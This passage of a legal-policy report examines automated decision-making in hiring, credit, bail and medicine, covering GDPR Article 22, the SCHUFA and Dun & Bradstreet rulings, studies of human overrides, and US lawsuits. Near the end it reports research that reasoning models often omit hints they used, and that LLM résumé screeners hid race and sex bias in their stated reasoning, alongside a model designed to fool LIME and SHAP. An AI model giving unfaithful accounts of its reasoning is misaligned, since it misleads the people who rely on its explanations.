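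These results are strong evidence against a law that lets employers decide whether it covers them and relies on complaints from people who may not know that software was involved. They are weaker evidence against advance duties in general. The EU's definition is harder to avoid because it includes ranking software even if a recruiter gives other criteria more weight. But European developers also make the first decision about whether an exemption applies, and the amendment has reduced the information they must enter in the database when they claim one.

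### Hiring rules in California and Illinois

California and Illinois have tied their newer rules more closely to discrimination law. Regulations in force in California since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated tools, and require employers to keep the related data for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim. This gives employers a practical reason to test well, since the results may help their defence. From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require notice, access to information and, in some cases, an opt-out when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in hiring.

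Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion.

### Cost, vague wording and paperwork

Critics object that duties like these are hardest on the companies least able to afford them. A large developer can spread the cost of testing and documentation over thousands of customers, while a small one may leave the market or sell itself to a competitor. The EU has partly accepted this point and lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The form reduces paperwork but not the cost of testing, which is about as high for a small company's software as for a large one's if the software affects as many people. Supporters can fairly answer that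 someone bears the consequences of errors in any case, and that without testing it is often the applicant or patient.

The wording of the duties is also vague. A developer has to judge whether its data are "sufficiently representative" and its remaining risks acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to make such terms concrete, and their absence was one of the EU's reasons for delay. The negligence test of what a reasonably competent professional would have done is just as vague, but courts have built up examples over a long time. The Commission has begun to do the same for recruitment, with many pages of examples, although a court could disagree with them.

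Paper compliance is the most serious problem of the three, because New York's experience shows that it can happen. A company can complete an impact assessment, name a trained overseer and publish an audit without changing which applicants the software ranks low. To fix that, a regulator would have to run the software on its own test applications and compare the results with what the developer reported.

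## Does the human reviewer make the decision?

Much of the law on decision algorithms assumes that a person can overrule them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court accepted a secret risk score in *Loomis* because the judge remained free to disregard it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Developers who are sued usually answer that their customers make the decisions. If the official decision-maker only confirms the software's output, a defendant or job applicant loses legal protection without getting a real review.

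A court rule or a job description is enough to give a reviewer formal authority to disagree with an algorithm. It is harder to show that reviewers use that authority. To do so, they need time to look at the file and an employer who won't punish disagreement. Courts have begun to ask about these facts, and researchers have measured what judges and doctors do when they see an algorithm's score.

### A credit score that was itself the decision

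A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but would not say which facts it had used or how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

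The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that it was if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The judges read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To assess its effect on the borrower, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

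The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't have that information. Under the judgment, SCHUFA itself owes the borrower "meaningful information about the logic involved". The meaning of that phrase was at issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The scoring is also unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, even if the borrower never objects. The judges left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

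The court looked at how lenders generally act on the score, which avoids the difficult question of what one loan officer was thinking. An employer that buys scores from an outside company and interviews almost nobody who scores below 70 seems to be in much the same position as the lenders, even if a recruiter signs every rejection.

The test has limits. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the result depended on a factual finding about refusals, and that the CJEU gave no percentage above which a score counts as the decision. A job applicant would need the employer's records on hundreds of other people to prove a similar pattern. Even then, the pattern might not show reliance on the score, because a loan officer who independently checked for unpaid debts would also refuse many of the people SCHUFA scored low.

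The reasoning about a gap does not fully apply to a hospital or employer that runs the software itself, because the same organisation produces the score and acts on it. The dispute is then again about what its staff did.

### Britain loosens the rule

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has replaced Article 22 with new rules, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, says they replace a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards. A company may now leave most significant decisions entirely to software, provided it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

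Tighter limits still apply when a solely automated decision uses sensitive data such as health records or ethnicity. These limits will normally cover diagnostic software but often won't cover software that ranks ordinary CVs, so British job applicants have lost more protection than British patients.

The Act describes a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, but the Act does not say how much involvement is enough. A minister can specify this for particular kinds of case through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on its guidance in March 2026.

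The same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that wording, a reviewer who could reject decisions but never did would be enough to keep them from counting as entirely automated. An employer with the same reviewer could easily fall short of meaningful involvement.

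Police and other law enforcement bodies have their own version of these rules. They may withhold the safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about the decision would prejudice an investigation. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may know nothing about this, so his protection depends on how carefully an official reconsiders the decision.

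Both the British and the European rules give organisations a reason to exaggerate the human's part in a decision. An employer might pay a recruiter to spend ten seconds confirming each of the software's rejections. If a court accepts that as meaningful, a rejected applicant cannot use these rules to demand a proper review, because the recruiter's check legally counts as one. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that other laws impose duties of review and transparency on many decisions outside these rules. It also says human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture.

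### The European proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The main dispute was over the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. The Commission wanted it to cover software's decisions even where a person could have made the same decision, which would have made it easier for a lender or an employer to claim the exception.

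Member states' first compromise draft deleted the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed a negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the two sides agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment continue to apply.

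### Good and bad overrides

A record of overrides proves that the human reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, and lawyers often treat it as proof that a human is really deciding. It does not show that the disagreement helps anyone.

Suppose software sorts 1,000 scans into "recall" and "clear" and gets 100 of them wrong. A radiologist overrides it 80 times. If 60 of those overrides correct an error and 20 change a correct result to a wrong one, total errors fall from 100 to 60. If she picks the 80 scans at random, she will on average correct 8 errors and create 72, raising the total to 164. In both cases she agrees with the software 92% of the time. When there are two possible answers, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right.

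A reviewer can therefore fail by following the software when it is wrong or by ignoring it when it is right. A reviewer who follows it too readily may need more time, or a rule that she record her own view before seeing the software's recommendation. One who ignores good advice may instead need evidence that the software works, and extra time could give him more chances to make mistakes.

### Kentucky's judges

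Some of the best evidence on judges ignoring an algorithm's advice comes from Kentucky. In 2011 a state law began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. For defendants with low or moderate scores, release without money bail became the default, and judges had to give a reason for departing from it.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used data on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to compare outcomes before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased. After Stevenson accounted for different trends in different regions, the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

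Her results are evidence against the fear that judges will follow any score they are shown. They are less reassuring for a defendant with a low score. If the judge sets bail he can't afford, his complaint is that the judge made the decision, when following the score would have freed him.

Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to override the lenient default for black defendants than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also adopted the default more readily, which widened the racial gap across the state.

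Albright's findings can be reconciled with Stevenson's. Albright studied the first bail decision and counted differences between counties as part of the result, while Stevenson studied detention and removed regional trends. Geography explained part of the gap, but that would not help a black defendant in a county where judges kept their old habits.

A later paper by Albright, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it, using a natural experiment in which judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the system advised release. A judge may therefore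 follow the algorithm without finding it persuasive, and the reasons the judge gives in court would not reveal this.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that only 10% of judges improved on the algorithm by overriding it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The successful 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. Angelova and her colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. A judge has good reason to depart from a score if she knows that the defendant's sister has offered to drive him to court, but not if she has become stricter because someone else's release made the news.

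This makes a general right to human review hard to value. It helps a defendant a lot if he gets one of the better judges, but with most of the others it may do nothing or harm him, and he cannot choose his judge. A court system could use results like these to give judges private feedback on their overrides, which would keep the decision with a human and give judges a chance to improve.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

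The Kentucky studies rely on comparisons across time and place, so other changes could have affected the results. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, instead ran a randomised trial in which the judge received the PSA report in some first-appearance cases and decided the rest without it.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed about 1,900 cases from the trial's early data. Providing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Tentative evidence suggested that it made decisions milder for women and stricter for men with high scores.

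In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues returned to the trial to test whether the PSA made decisions about cash bail more accurate. They found no improvement. Following the algorithm's recommendation in every case would have led to worse decisions than leaving them to the judge. It would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white defendants than on white ones.

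This seems to contradict the finding by Angelova and her colleagues that most of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm. The difference may be partly because the Dane County recommendation includes a local policy about which scores call for cash bail. If that policy is too strict, the recommendation will perform badly even when the underlying scores rank people reasonably well. The two studies also cover different courts, tools and judges. Neither supports a rule that the human or the algorithm should always prevail.

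The Dane County result helps the government against a due process claim, because judges whose decisions hardly change when they see the score are probably not handing the decision over to it. But the result also hurts the government, which has to show under *Mathews* what it gains from a procedure. A score that does not improve decisions is a weak reason to accept any added risk of error.

### Doctors given wrong advice

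Studies of clinicians give clearer evidence that people rely too much on software, because researchers can use cases with known answers and put deliberate errors in the software's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues did this in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group, chosen at random, saw advice without errors. For the other group, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice for three of the six cases. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and the other group averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

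The doctors were free to ignore the advice and had been trained to question it, so the result is a serious problem for any law that treats a qualified human as a sufficient safeguard. No group worked without the chatbot, so the result does not show that wrong advice is worse than none. Good advice may have caused some of the gap by raising the first group's scores. Written cases also leave out the patient, who might have said something that exposed the mistake.

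An earlier experiment is more relevant to the woman with a mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

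Doctors also underuse good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists an algorithm's predictions for chest X-rays. The predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but access to them did not improve diagnosis on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions, and treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same image.

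A hospital could check for both failures by occasionally adding scans with known diagnoses to the reading queue, some flagged incorrectly by the software and some correctly. The share of incorrect flags each radiologist rejects would be far better evidence of meaningful review than her signature on the report. The hospital would have to keep the planted scans away from real patients' records and urgent cases.

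### UnitedHealth's promise of decisions by clinicians

The most developed American lawsuit about whether humans actually make the decisions concerns insurance coverage rather than diagnosis. Gene Lokken, aged 91, was in a nursing facility recovering from a broken leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days because it considered him well enough to go home. His family then paid about $150,000 for his care until he died in 2023.

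His estate and other patients or their families sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in November 2023. They allege that the companies cut off coverage using a program called nH Predict instead of doctors' judgement. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that it makes coverage decisions. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide federal health benefits, mainly to older people. Federal law displaced several of the patients' state-law claims.

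The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth told members in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether they did, and Judge Tunheim has limited the contract claims to breaches of those documents.

The patients' case is therefore narrower than a general attack on algorithms. They need to prove only that the insurer broke a promise about who would decide, not that nH Predict was inaccurate. An accurate prediction would not be a complete defence. But an insurer could avoid this kind of claim in future by promising less, and a patient whose policy does not specify who decides would have to rely on another law.

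In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a case in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' own cases, and then ask for judgment. The court refused because the patients want to represent a nationwide class, and the facts about individual patients were too closely connected to the facts about practice in general. In an order of 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Elkins then decided which records the company had to hand over.

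| Records the patients asked for | Ruling |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its makers meant it to supplant doctors' decisions | Allowed |
| Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines | Refused |
| Internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program | Allowed |
| Savings expected on this kind of care when UnitedHealth bought naviHealth | Allowed |
| Government investigations into AI in these coverage decisions | Allowed |
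| Evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend coverage | Allowed |
| The companies' overall revenue and profits | Refused |

UnitedHealth also had to identify the medical directors and care coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. It had said that naming everyone involved would mean listing thousands of current and former employees.

Refusing access to the source code makes sense for this claim, because the code would show how the program calculated a length of stay but not whether a medical director felt able to disagree with it. Pay and disciplinary records are more useful. If coordinators lost bonuses for departing from the prediction, a written policy that they should use their own judgement would be weak evidence that they were free to do so. Records of frequent departures without consequences would support UnitedHealth's account.

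The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Elkins used this finding to explain why older records were relevant, since they would let the patients compare practice before and after. The timing alone does not prove that the program caused the increase, since the company may have changed other policies too.

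The patients suing UnitedHealth later argued in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members had overpaid for their plans, because they did not get the clinician review they had paid for. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The patients said the request came far too late. On 1 September 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to add the defence and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts. At that point no court had ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

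### Claims reviewed in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, another large American insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 with the help of a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients then sued in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*), alleging that doctors signed off denials in batches without opening the files. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

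Cigna disputes this account. It has said that PxDx is a simple tool that checks whether the code for a procedure matches an approved diagnosis. It has also said that the tool does not prevent anyone from getting care because it runs after treatment, but a patient may still have to pay the bill.

If the 1.2-second figure is right, it is stronger evidence than anything yet public in *Lokken*, because nobody can read a medical file that quickly. Cigna's best answer is that a mismatch between codes requires no medical judgement and so does not need a doctor's attention. That may be true of some claims, but it is a poor answer where the policy or state law requires a doctor to decide whether treatment was medically necessary.

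California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make decisions about medical necessity, and bars insurers from leaving denials to AI. It sets no minimum review time, so a dispute like the one over Cigna would still depend on records of what the doctor opened and for how long.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying a different approach, openly reducing the human's role as experience accumulates. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

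A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, so the physician makes those decisions. For the next 400 patients, the system decides and a physician reviews each decision afterward. After that, the system still decides, but a physician checks only a weekly sample.

The thresholds are small for detecting rare harm. If a physician finds no serious errors among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit is about 0.6%. That rate may be tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be high for a drug that can cause lasting injury. The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physician notices the errors, and the trial in Pakistan is a reason to test that assumption too.

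## Can a person be given reasons that allow a challenge?

The person affected by a decision can sometimes catch an error that the human reviewer missed, but only if she knows roughly what the software relied on. The EU seemed to promise her this information when it adopted the GDPR in 2016. Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether the promise was binding, and the CJEU settled the main point only in 2025.

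### The dispute over the GDPR

Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, states that someone facing a solely automated decision should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22, which is binding, includes a right to contest the decision but not a right to an explanation. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that a recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot create a right that the article omits. They also distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision. Article 15 describes the information a company must give in the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which apply when the company obtains someone's data, usually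 before it has decided anything. On their reading, those words could therefore cover only the system in general. A lender might comply by telling applicants that it considers income, debts and payment history.

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use her other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation were separate. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands it and knows her own data can work out why she got her result. This is true of the PSA but much less so of a neural network, because nobody can work out a particular image's score from a general description of the network.

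### A phone contract for €10 a month

A case from Austria tested these readings. A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer known as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret.

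CK won in October 2019 and the ruling became final. But when she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city declined, saying the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had said only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the original refusal.

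CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

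The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The judges relied on Recital 71 and on the purpose of the right, since nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Selbst and Powles were therefore right on the main point. Wachter and her colleagues had also pointed out that the rules are limited to solely automated decisions, and the judgment did not change that.

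The agency must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, however complicated its method is. The word "actually" matters because the account based on equal weighting did not fit the refusal. If the Vienna court confirms that the real assessment differed from the one CK received, the agency must explain the difference.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because most people could not understand the formula or find what they need in the description. The judges suggested that the agency might instead tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is easier to use than the expert's list but harder to check. The expert wanted CK to be able to catch the agency in a false explanation, but with a short explanation she has to trust the agency unless a regulator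 or court looks at the underlying material.

The CJEU ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It might, for example, let CK learn that her address lowered her score, but not by how many points. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because the law fixed the outcome in advance. Recent Developments in European Consumer Law's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) called the ruling only a first step, since consumers still cannot obtain the disputed information directly.

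CK's challenge was also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had won a final judgment, and the national court must still decide the case, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract or a job that the employer filled years ago.

### What the ruling means for hiring and health

The dispute concerned credit, but the provision the CJEU interpreted covers automated decisions generally, and Recital 71 gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. A job applicant can therefore ask for the same kind of explanation if software rejects them automatically or, under the SCHUFA judgment, if the employer draws strongly on an outside company's score. If a recruiter really makes the decision, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead.

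Most patients gain less because a radiologist normally reads the scan, so the decision is not solely automated. But people have a right to a copy of their personal data whether or not a decision is automated. The CJEU treated the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet generated about CK as data she could demand. By the same reasoning, a patient could request a suspicion score that the hospital stored about her, and a job applicant could request her ranking score, even if neither had a right to learn how the software produced it.

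### Three kinds of reason for one rejection

Suppose an employer's software gives applicants five points for each year of relevant experience and four for each required skill it finds in the résumé, and deducts two points for each month out of work in the past three years. Applicants with at least 50 points get an interview. Ana has six years of experience, seven of the skills and a six-month gap, so she scores 46 and the software rejects her.

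| Factor | Points per unit | Ana's record | Ana's points | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with the average interviewee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | +5 | 6 years | 30 | +10 | −5 |
| Skills found | +4 | 7 skills | 28 | +4 | −4 |
| Time out of work | −2 | 6 months | −12 | −4 | −8 |
| Total | | | 46 | +10 | −17 |

The employer could give Ana the factors and weights in the first two columns. She could then check the arithmetic and object to the policy, for instance by asking why two and a half months out of work cancel a year of experience.

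It could instead tell her how much each factor contributed to her result. In a formula that adds up points, like this one, a factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and a comparison value. The average applicant here has four years of experience, six skills and a four-month gap, and the average interviewee has seven years, eight skills and a two-month gap. Ana's experience therefore counts in her favour if she is compared with the average applicant, but against her if she is compared with the average interviewee. Both statements are correct, so an employer that reports contributions needs to name the comparison. SHAP, a widely used method, extends the idea to complex models by averaging each factor's effect over many combinations of the others.

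A counterfactual is the smallest change that would have altered the result. Ana, for example, would have reached 50 with one more skill, or with a gap of four months instead of six. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, proposed with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018) that companies offer counterfactuals voluntarily. The CJEU suggested something similar in CK's case.

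These two counterfactuals point to different remedies. If Ana has the missing skill but described it in words the software did not recognise, she can correct her résumé and ask the employer to reconsider. If she lacks the skill, she can take a course. If she was out of work because of cancer treatment, she cannot shorten the gap now, but knowing that she would have got an interview without it gives her grounds to argue that the rule discriminates against people with disabilities. An employer that told her only about the skill would steer her away from a lawsuit, even though its explanation was true.

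Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan similarly argued in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that whoever chooses the explanation gains power over the person who receives it. Mathematics alone cannot settle the choice, because there is no common unit for judging whether one skill is a smaller change than two months. A rule requiring several counterfactuals, including at least one about something the applicant could not change, would give the employer less room to choose.

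### Rudin's case for simple models

All of Ana's reasons are reliable because anyone can read the formula. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that serious decisions should rest on models people can read in this way. The usual alternative is to build a complex model and explain it with a second, simpler one. Rudin pointed out that the simpler model must sometimes be wrong about the complex one, because nobody would need the complex one if the two always agreed. If they agree 90% of the time, one person in ten may get an explanation that does not fit the decision.

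She also denied that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and number of convictions. Her group had built a model that uses a few rules to predict rearrest within two years. It predicts a rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant could see which rule applied to him and whether his record was right. He could also object to the use of his sex. Eric Loomis had to make that objection without knowing how COMPAS used sex.

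The strongest argument against banning opaque models is that neural networks read medical scans far better than any short list of rules, and a single pixel means nothing to a patient. If an opaque model finds cancers that an interpretable one misses, banning it could leave some women's cancers undetected. Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for reasons doctors did not understand, and that careful testing matters more than explanation.

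Rudin's group has tried to meet this objection with a neural network for mammograms that compares the edge of a mass with examples from earlier cases (Barnett and colleagues, 2021). It performed at least as well as an uninterpretable network, but it classified masses that someone had already located, which is only part of reading a scan.

Simple models can also fail to help the people who use them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. But they were judging other people's apartments, whereas Ana knows why she was out of work, so she may notice an error in her own score that a recruiter would miss.

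Rudin suggested only that nobody should use an opaque model for certain serious decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. That condition seems easy to meet for bail, where the data are mostly a short criminal record, and the PSA already comes close to her ideal. It is harder to meet for scans. Résumés fall between the two, because an employer can score a few listed facts with a formula like the one that rejected Ana, but many developers now use language models to interpret the whole text.

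### Whether explanations match what the model did

The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so the explanation must be true as well as plausible. Researchers have found several ways that explanations of complex models fall short of this standard.

Some methods of explaining a network's decision about an image produce a heat map meant to mark the areas that mattered most. Adebayo and colleagues tested such methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, which erased what it had learned. Some methods still produced much the same map, so their maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. Other methods passed the test.

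A developer can also deliberately design a model so that explanation methods give misleading results. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, alter a person's data in many ways and measure how the score changes. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes a model that decided by race when it received real defendants' records but switched to a harmless factor when it detected the altered ones. The explanations often left race out of the most important factors. This matters for lawsuits because the company being sued would normally generate the explanation itself.

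Language models can write fluent reasons, which makes the problem harder to notice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, their written reasoning mentioned it on average only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have overtaken both, so the percentages are out of date, but they are still a good reason to test a model's written reasons before accepting them.

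Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), they gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race and sex. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, generally in favour of black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias, so a rejected white man given that reasoning as his explanation would have read only about his qualifications.

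Counterfactuals have an advantage here because an investigator can test one by rerunning the software with one fact changed, as Kleinberg and colleagues proposed. If the output varies from run to run, the investigator must repeat the test many times and compare rates. Suppose Ana's résumé leads to an interview in 30 runs out of 100 with the six-month gap and in 70 without it. The gap clearly affects her chances, whatever reason the software produced. A right to an explanation is therefore much more useful if a regulator can check a sample of the explanations companies send out.

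### The Eightfold lawsuit

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15, and Colorado's duty to explain unfavourable automated decisions does not start until January 2027. Two job applicants in California are instead trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and sell reports on them, including reports on their character or personal characteristics for use in hiring. Employers and background-check companies already follow it when they check an applicant's past.

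Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, which develops hiring software, on 20 January 2026. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025, through web addresses that contained Eightfold's name, and got no interview. According to Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Eightfold gives employers a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The score allegedly reflects skills and job titles, as well as predictions about an applicant's future jobs and how likely she is to join a company of that kind.

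The complaint alleges that Eightfold adds information from outside sources, such as social media profiles and location data, to what applicants submit. Eightfold denies the allegations. It has said that it does "not scrape social media and the like", as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reported, and that its platform uses data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by its customers.

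If the Act applies, an employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a description of their rights. The company that produced the report must investigate disputed information and correct it where appropriate. Kistler wants this chance to respond. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me", she said in the *New York Times*, as quoted by The National Law Review.

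These rights would help most with factual errors. If the report gave the wrong end date for Kistler's last job, she could prove the right one. She would find it much harder to disprove a label such as "introvert", which Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) includes in its account of the complaint. The Act does not require a reporting company to disclose "risk scores or predictors" when a person asks for her file. Kistler might see her Match Score in the copy the employer must give her before rejecting her, but she would have no clear right to the weights. Even if she wins, applicants could get less explanation than the CJEU promised CK, though they would get it before the rejection and without having to suspect that software was involved.

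In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). Whether it is one may depend largely on where its information comes from. A program that scores only the résumé Kistler sent to PayPal looks like PayPal's own tool. A company that keeps her data from one application and uses it to evaluate her for another employer looks more like a credit bureau, and the complaint alleges that Eightfold's privacy policy allows this. The hardest case is a program that scores her using only her résumé but learned from a billion other people's profiles, because it relies on outside data that contains no information about her.

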